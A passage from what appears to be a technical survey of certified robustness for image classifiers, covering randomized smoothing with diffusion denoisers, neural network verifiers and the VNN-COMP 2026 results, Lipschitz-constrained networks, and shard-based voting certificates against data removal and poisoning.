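For σ = 0.5, measured on the model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8. One diffusion model can therefore work for every noise level. Training on many levels also makes it a better denoiser. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier was right on 60% of the denoised images when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level, and on 72% when it was trained on the full range.

Carlini and colleagues apply the denoising step once, although image generators usually apply it hundreds of times. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while repeated steps add fresh noise and fill in sharp details that weren't in the original, sometimes changing what the image shows. A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step, raising one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 54% at σ = 1.0. However, it ran the diffusion model 35 times per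 noisy copy.

The following ImageNet results, which Carlini and colleagues compiled, are now history:

| Method | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.5 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (2019) | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Adversarial training of the vote (2019) | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33% | 6% | not reported |
| Ensemble of networks (2021) | 47% | 40% | 23% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71% | 38% | 13% |

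Each figure is the method's best result across three noise levels, so a row can describe three different classifiers. The diffusion row also benefits from a larger classifier pretrained on extra data. On CIFAR-10, though, Carlini and colleagues got similar results without extra data by fine-tuning a smaller classifier on denoised images.

The diffusion denoiser's advantage disappears at large radii. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise even a single denoising step produces content from the wrong class. The number of samples may also contribute, since they drew 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000. With σ = 1.0 and the usual α of 0.001, an image can be certified at radius 3.0 only if at most three of the 10,000 copies get a different label.

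More recently, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, used several denoising steps and let each depend on the results of the previous ones. They treat each step as a differentially private computation, add up the privacy losses, and convert the total into a certificate. On ImageNet, this improved both certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images.

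### Why one noise level is not enough

Smoothing requires a choice of σ with any denoiser. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 3.20 for σ = 1.0, but the heavier noise destroys much of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested the models of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87% at σ = 0.25 to 48% at σ = 1.0. They also found that the σ that gives the largest radius varies widely from image to image, which suggests choosing it separately for each one.

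Choosing σ separately for each image can break the proof. Suppose a program picks σ = 0.5 for an image and 90% of the noisy copies get the same label, for an apparent radius of 0.64. An attacker then changes the image by 0.1, and the program picks σ = 1.0 for the altered image. This gives a different smoothed classifier, so the votes collected with σ = 0.5 don't guarantee that the label stays the same. Some earlier methods avoided this problem by storing a region with a fixed σ around each image they had already processed, but the answer for a new image then depended on which images had come before it.

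Sun and colleagues proved that σ only needs to stay constant near the image. If the program picks the same σ for every input within a distance R_σ, and the ordinary certificate with that σ has radius R_c, then the prediction stays the same up to a distance of

min(R_σ, R_c).

Within that distance, every input gets the same σ, so the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier, whatever σ the program assigns to inputs further away.

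A second round of smoothing establishes R_σ. A small network chooses σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each of many noisy copies of the image, and the most common choice is used. The noise for this vote always has σ = 1.0, so the ordinary theorem applies. If the choice of σ is certified up to 0.4 and the classification up to 0.64, the final radius is the smaller value, 0.4. Each of the two votes gets half of the permitted failure probability, which reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 in one example.

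To train the small network, Sun and colleagues estimate each training image's radius under every candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies. They give more weight to mistakes that reduce the radius more. For an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice of σ loses the full 1.6, while for one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 it loses only 0.1. For ImageNet, preparing these examples took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

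The method is compared with Multiscale, an earlier method that picks the largest σ that still certifies the image. Both include some fine-tuning, while the rows with a fixed σ use the downloaded models unchanged.

| Dataset and method | Unaltered images | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
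| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet, Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet, Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

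Sun and colleagues report that the dual method improves on Multiscale by a relative 15.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 17.1% on ImageNet at radius 1.0, or six and seven percentage points. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual method up to radius 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. The dual method's advantage over that fixed σ is that one classifier also certifies some images at larger radii. On ImageNet at radius 2.0, however, both Multiscale and a fixed σ of 1.0 certify more images than the dual method.

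So choosing σ per image reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. The network that chooses σ must itself work under heavy noise, and its own certificate limits the final radius. When Sun and colleagues added a fourth noise level, 0.75, to the options, certified accuracy fell at every radius they report.

### Different noise for different pixels

The amount of noise can also vary within an image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) adds less noise to pixels that matter more, such as those near the centre. If pixel value i receives noise with standard deviation σ_i, dividing each coordinate by its σ_i reduces the problem to ordinary smoothing with equal noise on every pixel. In the original coordinates, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions with more noise.

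The guaranteed l2 radius is the distance the certified region extends in its shortest direction. With two coordinates, noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0, and a vote of 90%, the region extends 0.32 in one direction and 1.28 in the other, so the radius is 0.32. Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the region's volume, which is 0.64 here. This measure is not a guaranteed radius, because changes of length 0.64 can lie outside the region.

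Their proof is straightforward when all images share one noise pattern. They also propose a version that computes the pattern from each unaltered image and assumes that altered copies receive the same noise. In use, a system often receives only the altered image and would compute the pattern from that. The guarantee then does not cover the system's answer unless someone also proves, as Sun and colleagues do for a single σ, that the attacker cannot change the noise.

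A similar mistake can occur when a system discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the remaining votes look more decisive, so the usual formula can give too large a radius. If the system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the rest agree, only 9% of all copies support the answer. The share discarded can also change as the input moves. In their one-dimensional example, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives the correct 0.10. They also found such failures in a filter other researchers had released.

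### Which images lose accuracy

The noise used in smoothing lowers accuracy even without an attack. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. Smoothing lowers this to 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0.

Smoothing can reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. In the earlier example on the number line, the smoothed classifier never returned class −1, because the base classifier returned it only on a narrow interval. The smoothed classifier returns such a class only if its interval extends more than about 0.67σ to each side of its centre.

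This effect is much stronger in high dimensions. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image has a typical length of 194. If the network returns a class only inside a ball with a radius of 150, nearly all noisy copies of the image at its centre land outside, and the smoothed classifier never returns that class. Training on noisy images can push the boundaries outward, but where the noisy copies of two classes overlap, one class can gain votes only if the other loses them. Average certified accuracy can therefore fail to show that smoothing has almost eliminated some classes.

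### The barrier in high dimensions

All the radii above are for the l2 norm. Studies of attacks on images often limit the change to each pixel value instead, typically to 8/255, which is a limit in the l-infinity norm. A 224 × 224 image with three colours has d = 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of

(8/255) · √150,528 ≈ 12.2.

An l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees stability when each of the 150,528 values changes by at most 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.33/255. Ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255, so this guarantee does not cover shifting every value by one step. Certifying an l2 radius of 12.2 from 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, over three times the full range of a pixel value, even if the network gave every copy the same label.

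*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that no kind of noise avoids the growth with dimension if the guarantee has to hold for every base classifier. If the noise were easy to tell apart from the same noise shifted by an allowed change, some base classifier would return A on the original noise and B on the shifted noise, and the prediction would flip. The noise must therefore look almost the same after every allowed shift.

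When each of an image's d values may change by up to ε, the allowed shifts include at least d/2 mutually perpendicular ones of l2 length ε√d. To mask each of these shifts, the noise must spread over a comparable distance in that direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the noise must then grow in proportion to ε²d², and its variance per value in proportion to ε²d. For the same ε, an image with four times as many pixels therefore needs noise with twice the standard deviation.

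Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value. They found that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on the input dimension d, so the certified l-infinity radius shrinks like 1/√d. Greg Yang and colleagues found the same scaling that year for any smoothing method that uses only how often the network returns each label.

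The theorem of Blum and colleagues gives the rate of growth, but its constant is small. Suppose we want to certify 8/255 for every image whose leading class is more than 50 percentage points ahead. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, their inequality requires a typical noise level of at least 0.61 per value, while Gaussian noise with the usual formula needs about 18. A network can still recognise many images at a noise level of 0.61, so the theorem alone does not rule out useful certificates at this image size, though it does show that they become impossible as images grow. The theorem also depends on the assumption that the base classifier is arbitrary, so it does not apply to proofs that use a particular network's structure, such as a small Lipschitz constant.

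### Guarantees that hold on average

Computing time also limits smoothing. Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds to certify one small CIFAR-10 image using 10,000 noisy copies with ordinary smoothing, and 23 seconds with the dual method. At 14 seconds each, certifying all 10,000 test images would take about 39 hours.

One way to reduce the sampling is to accept errors on a small share of inputs. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) use a single noisy copy of each image to produce a set of possible labels. On average over images, the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, even if an attacker has altered the image. Their later certificates, mentioned in the previous section, apply the same idea by replacing most of the sampling with a simple test of the network's confidence on one noisy copy.

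To set the threshold for this test, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They count the images that pass the simple test but fail the full certificate, and raise the threshold until these are a small enough share of the whole sample. An attacker could increase this share, so they set its target below the permitted error rate α, at Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) for radius r. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75.

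These targets explain why the method works best at small radii. On ImageNet with a standard network, the basic method certified 29% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 55% for full smoothing. At radius 0.75, it certified none, while full smoothing certified 46%. The calculation always allows for one extra error, so reaching a target of 0.08% takes about 1,200 calibration images, more than the experiment used. A version that draws many noisy copies of each calibration image reaches radius 0.75 on a larger network.

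The resulting guarantee is that, whatever allowed change an attacker makes to each image,

P(the image passes and its prediction has changed) ≤ α.

This probability covers the choice of image, the sample used to set the threshold, and the random noise. It therefore gives no guarantee for any particular image, and the error rate can exceed α for a rare class or an unlucky calibration sample. In one test at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.8%. The guarantee also requires the unaltered images to come from the same source as the calibration sample. The attacker may alter each image but must not choose which kinds of images arrive or know the noise in advance.

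The limit is also a share of all images, not just those that pass, so if 29% pass and α is 5%, up to 17% of the passing images could have changed predictions. The measured rate at radius 0.5 was much lower, at 0.26% of all images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. At radius 0.14, running the full certificate only on images that failed the simple test averaged 829 network runs per image instead of 2,000, but the combined procedure still limits errors only on average.

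## What can be proved by analysing the network itself, without noise?

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its proof has to allow for the worst classifier that would produce the same vote. A verifier is a program that reads the weights, so it only has to consider the network it is given. It passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the layers and computes limits on the output scores. If the predicted class provably scores higher than every other class for all of those inputs, the prediction cannot change. The certificate covers the network itself instead of a smoothed version, and it has no failure probability. Verifiers also work directly with l-infinity changes, for which smoothing is weakest.

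### Carrying a range through the layers

Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, w·x + b, and then applies a simple function. The most common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone. If every input can move by up to r, the sum can move in either direction by up to

r · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating these two steps for every layer is called interval bound propagation, and it takes about as much computing as two ordinary predictions. The ranges always contain every value the neurons can take, but they tend to widen from layer to layer because the method treats neurons as if they varied independently, even though they all depend on the same input.

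A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the problem. Let

a = ReLU(x + 1), b = ReLU(x), s = a − b + 0.25,

and let the network predict class A whenever s is positive. For x at or below −1, both neurons are 0 and s is 0.25. From there s rises to 1.25 at x = 0 and stays at that value. So s is always positive, and no change to x can alter the prediction.

Suppose we try to prove this for x = 0 and changes of up to 1. Then a lies between 0 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1, so the interval lower bound on s is 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75, and the proof fails. But s can't actually be that low, because a would have to be 0 while b is 1, and a is 0 only at x = −1 while b is 1 only at x = 1.

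### Straight lines instead of numbers

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of this connection by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the input. Between −1 and 1, x + 1 is never negative, so a equals x + 1 exactly. The graph of b bends at 0 and lies on or below the straight line joining its end points, so b is at most (x + 1)/2. Putting the two together gives

s ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.25,

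which is at least 0.25 over the whole range. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the score. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight, until only the inputs remain.

The linear bound also fails for changes of up to 2, because a now bends inside the range too. The upper bound on b is b ≤ x/2 + 1, and the lower bound on a is a ≥ α(x + 1), which holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. The resulting lower bound on s is −0.75 with α = 1 and −0.25 with the best slope, α = 0.5. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. The method stays sound whichever of these slopes the search picks, because a poor choice only weakens the bound.

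### Splitting into cases

The solution is to treat the two sides of the bend at x = 0 separately. If x ≥ 0, then b = x and a = x + 1, so s is exactly 1.25. If x ≤ 0, then b = 0 and a is at least 0, so s is at least 0.25. Both cases are safe, and together they cover every input.

| Lower bound on s | Changes up to 1 | Changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| Linear bound, slope 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
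| Linear bound, best slope | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Linear bound after one split | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could be either positive or negative, computes new bounds for each case, drops any case the bounds prove safe, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left, when it finds an input that changes the prediction, or when time runs out. With 40 undecided neurons there could be about a trillion cases, so the method is practical only if it drops most of them early.

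Results from an annual competition suggest how much splitting adds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. SuperSimple proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 using the same kind of linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search.

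### Why exact answers are hard in general

One of the competition's benchmarks shows why complete verification is NP-complete. It turns logic puzzles into networks whose inputs lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the condition "p or q or not r", the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out intermediate values such as 0.5, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Some input makes all these outputs zero exactly when all the conditions can hold at once, and deciding whether they can is a classic NP-complete problem.

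A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Some puzzles can still be easy. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, each of which had up to 100 variables.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train the network to make the proof easier. In certified training, they compute the loss from the worst scores that the interval bounds allow, so training shrinks the intervals as well as the errors. MTL-IBP, a recent version, combines this loss with the loss on images altered by an ordinary attack.

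This lowers accuracy for two reasons. A network that must give the same answer throughout a region has to ignore any detail that an allowed change could erase, even if the detail helps on unaltered images. Training on loose bounds also penalises networks that are stable but hard to bound. The two-neuron network above is stable everywhere, but interval training would penalise it as if it failed by 0.75 and push its weights towards a simpler network.

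Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks for the competition and checked each on 10,000 test images with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column counts timeouts as certified, which gives an upper limit on the share of images that are both correctly classified and stable.

| Images and l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
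|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

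At 2/255 the wide network looks almost six points worse than the standard one, but its upper limit is two points higher. It may well be more stable, and the verifier may have run out of time before proving it. In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. Ladner and colleagues call verification time a major bottleneck for further progress in this kind of training.

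### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, whose results appeared in July. The best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track earned 100 points, so the maximum score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

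These are the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
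| Certified-training networks | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have only five inputs that can vary, so a verifier can split the input range into small pieces. The 18 VGG-16 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes, so the perfect score on these instances is hard to compare with other results. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

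The vision transformers are by far the smallest image models in the table, but were among the hardest to certify. They have two or three layers, and each pixel value may change by at most 1/255. The benchmark excludes images that a simple CROWN-style method could certify and images for which an attack succeeded, so 123 out of 200 is a success rate on hard cases, not a certified accuracy. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images were similarly selected.

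Verification has become much faster since the field began. The first checks of the aircraft networks, in 2017, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 instances with a time limit of about two minutes per instance.

### How a proof can be wrong

A certificate is reliable only if the program that computes it is correct. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts combine false proofs with claimed counterexamples that failed the organisers' checks, and only the false proofs are false certificates. Agate's developer traced its poor result largely to a late bug that wrote out invalid counterexamples. Most of the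 errors by NeuralSAT and nnenum came from one benchmark on classifying sentences.

False proofs are harder to catch, since the organisers can only penalise one if somebody finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 instances, although no other tool proved more than 123 and ACT placed tenth overall. ACT may be right, but the benchmark contains almost no instances with counterexamples, so the scoring could hardly have exposed a mistake. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. SobolBox also earned points for proofs that its developer calls unsound, because they rest on a search for counterexamples that found none. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for unsound proofs by including deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN made its single error on that benchmark.

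Rounding can undermine these proofs as well as smoothing certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore place a score close to the boundary on different sides of it. Rounding can also distort the verifier's own bounds. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but the fastest verifiers run mostly on graphics cards.

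In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property for changes of up to 1/255 while another reported a counterexample with a change slightly larger than 1/255, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, the altered input must satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment, and the output may miss the required condition by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference run also rounds its numbers, so borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

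### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers, the networks behind language models, use an operation called attention, which lets each position in a text or image draw on all the others. Attention computes a score for every pair of positions by multiplying two vectors, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and uses these weights to average another set of vectors. Both the scores and the average involve multiplying uncertain numbers together, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them only by fixed weights. A straight line can't approximate a product closely over a wide range, so the bounds loosen quickly as the ranges grow.

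Interval arithmetic also gives loose bounds on a softmax-weighted average, because it ignores that the weights must sum to 1. Suppose there are two positions, each with a score between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both positions hold the value 10, their weighted average is always exactly 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6.

Many verifiers therefore use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as the points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by a factor between −1 and 1. Several quantities can share the same factor. If two weights are 0.5 + 0.38e and 0.5 − 0.38e, where e is the shared factor, their sum is always 1. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses shared factors to bound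 the differences between softmax outputs. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another, but every nonlinear step adds an error term, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, and a deep transformer has many such steps.

Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides by a number that depends on the input. The vision-transformer benchmark instead uses batch normalisation, whose scale is fixed after training. Its results therefore come from transformers that are both tiny and simplified for the verifier.

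In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use bounds with adjustable parameters, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes, and report that the advantage over earlier bounds grows with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The method starts from the first-order effect of the input on the model's scores and adds a remainder to cover everything else. Computing the first-order effect for all 50,257 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) was intractable, so the method does so for only a limited number. The experiment covered 50 samples for each size of change. A certificate of this kind concerns small shifts in the vectors that represent the text, and it is sound only if the bound on the remainder is sound.

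In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind NeuralSAT, followed with *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step "towards" a way of representing sets of values for verifying large GPT models. The group's existing tool, NeuralSAT, is still far from handling large models. In July, it proved 63 of the 200 vision-transformer instances, on models with well under a thousandth of GPT-2's parameters.

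### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Instead of bounding a finished network, designers can build one whose output can only change slowly. If K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score f, the sign of f(x) cannot change within a distance of

|f(x)| / K.

This is the linear classifier's formula with K in place of ‖w‖. With several classes, the designer applies it to the lead over each rival class and keeps the smallest radius. Once K is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the network.

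The easy way to bound K is to multiply the layers' constants, but the result can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is a quarter of what it should be. The error compounds with depth. If each of 32 layers contributes a 10% overestimate, the final bound is about 21 times too large.

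Orthogonal matrices avoid this. They rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so no layer stretches a direction that another layer shrinks. Each layer's constant is exactly 1, and so is the product of the constants. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used such matrices to scale this approach to between one and two billion parameters. In place of a ReLU, their network takes the absolute value of some coordinates, which never increases the distance between two points.

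LipNeXt also has no attention, because the Lipschitz constant of attention is hard to control. To mix information between neighbouring pixels, it shifts part of the data by one position in each direction. Hu and colleagues justify the shift by proving that a convolution that acts on one channel at a time and preserves all distances can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

An ordinary training step would leave the matrices no longer orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every step. They approximate the rotation with a few terms of a series, and the error accumulates. After each pass through the training data, they remove it by resetting every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Rounding presumably still leaves the stored matrices slightly off, so a strict proof would need a K just above 1.

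The results on ImageNet, with separately trained LipNeXt models for the two l2 radii, are as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Unaltered images | Certified at 1 | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | not reported | not reported | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | not reported | not reported | 52.3% | 40.7% |
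| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, but at 36/255 (about 0.14) the two-billion-parameter model is only half a point ahead of a network less than a twentieth its size that was trained with extra images. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added about one point at each radius. Still, accuracy kept rising with size, whereas earlier networks of this type stopped improving at much smaller sizes.

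### Compared with smoothing

For l2 changes to large images, smoothing is well ahead. At radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt reached 22.4%, while smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reached 52.4%, though the smoothing system used models pretrained on other data. But LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per image instead of thousands, never abstains, and has no failure probability.

For l-infinity changes to small images, the order is reversed, and certified training does better than smoothing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74. Even at the smaller l2 radius of 1.5, the smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested certified at most 12.5% of images, while certified training reached 35.49% for the full l-infinity change. At 2/255, an l2 length of 0.43, the two approaches are much closer.

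Computing time varies more for verifiers than for smoothing, which runs the network a fixed number of times for each image. Interval bounds take almost no time to compute, but a branch-and-bound search may finish in two seconds or run for a thousand without a result. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested faster bound propagation on networks with up to 13.6 million neurons. This speeds up each case in the search but does not limit the number of cases.

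A verifier needs the network's weights, so only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with them, can produce the certificate. Smoothing does not need the weights and can certify an existing classifier, whereas the best results from direct analysis come from networks trained for certification from the start.

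## How can voting among separately trained models guarantee stability when data is removed?

The certificates in the last three sections apply only to a fixed trained model. Retraining after a record is deleted changes the weights, so a proof about the old network does not apply to the new one. Exact tracking of a deletion's effect through a whole training run has worked only for very small models. The alternative is to train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Deleting a record can then affect only the model trained on it, however unpredictable the training is.

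### One shard, one model, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any data point into a whole number, assigns each training point to one of k shards. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the shard number.
2. They train one model on each shard, using nothing from the other shards.
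3. For a new input, each model votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

Suppose someone adds or removes r training points. Each point belongs to exactly one shard, so at most r shards change. A model trained on an unchanged shard is the same model as before and casts the same vote. At most r votes can therefore change. At worst, they all move from the leading class to the runner-up, which closes the gap between the two by 2r. With n_A votes for the leader and n_B for the runner-up, the prediction stays the same as long as

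2r ≤ n_A − n_B − t,

where t is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 if it loses them.

Suppose models trained on 250 separate shards cast 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. After 44 changes to the training data, "cat" still leads 106 to 104 in the worst case. A 45th change could produce a tie at 105, so the certificate covers 45 changes if "cat" wins ties and 44 if it doesn't. Each change can be the removal or insertion of one training point. Altering an existing point counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different shard.

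The proof assumes that one changed point can switch its model's vote to any class. Real models seldom change their vote over one deletion, so the true removal radius is usually larger than the certified one. The guarantee depends on how many shards the changes affect, not on how many points change. If a company deletes 5,000 records that all lie in 40 of the shards, at most 40 votes can change, and the company needs to retrain only those 40 models.

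### Keeping the shards separate

The hash must depend only on the point itself. If an engineer instead splits a file of 50,000 records into consecutive blocks of 200, deleting the first record moves every later record up by one place, so all 250 blocks change and the proof fails.

Shared preprocessing can also leak information between shards. Levine and Feizi adapted published training code that rescaled images using averages over the whole training set, so deleting one image would have slightly changed the input to every model. They instead computed the averages separately for each shard.

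Training must also be deterministic, since the proof relies on an unchanged shard giving an unchanged model. Levine and Feizi sort the points in each shard before training and use the shard's number as the random seed. For deletions, the operator can more easily keep the models whose shards didn't change instead of retraining them. This doesn't work for poisoning, because the guarantee is about how the system would have behaved if trained on clean data, and no models trained on that data exist to keep.

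With a hash as simple as a sum of pixel values, an attacker can easily choose which shard a new image lands in. This does not weaken the certificate, which already covers the worst choice. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, still propose a hash that gives the pixels secret random weights, which makes the shard harder for an attacker to choose. This hash almost never gives two images the same value, so it can also be used to sort them quickly.

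### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of removals or insertions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
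| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
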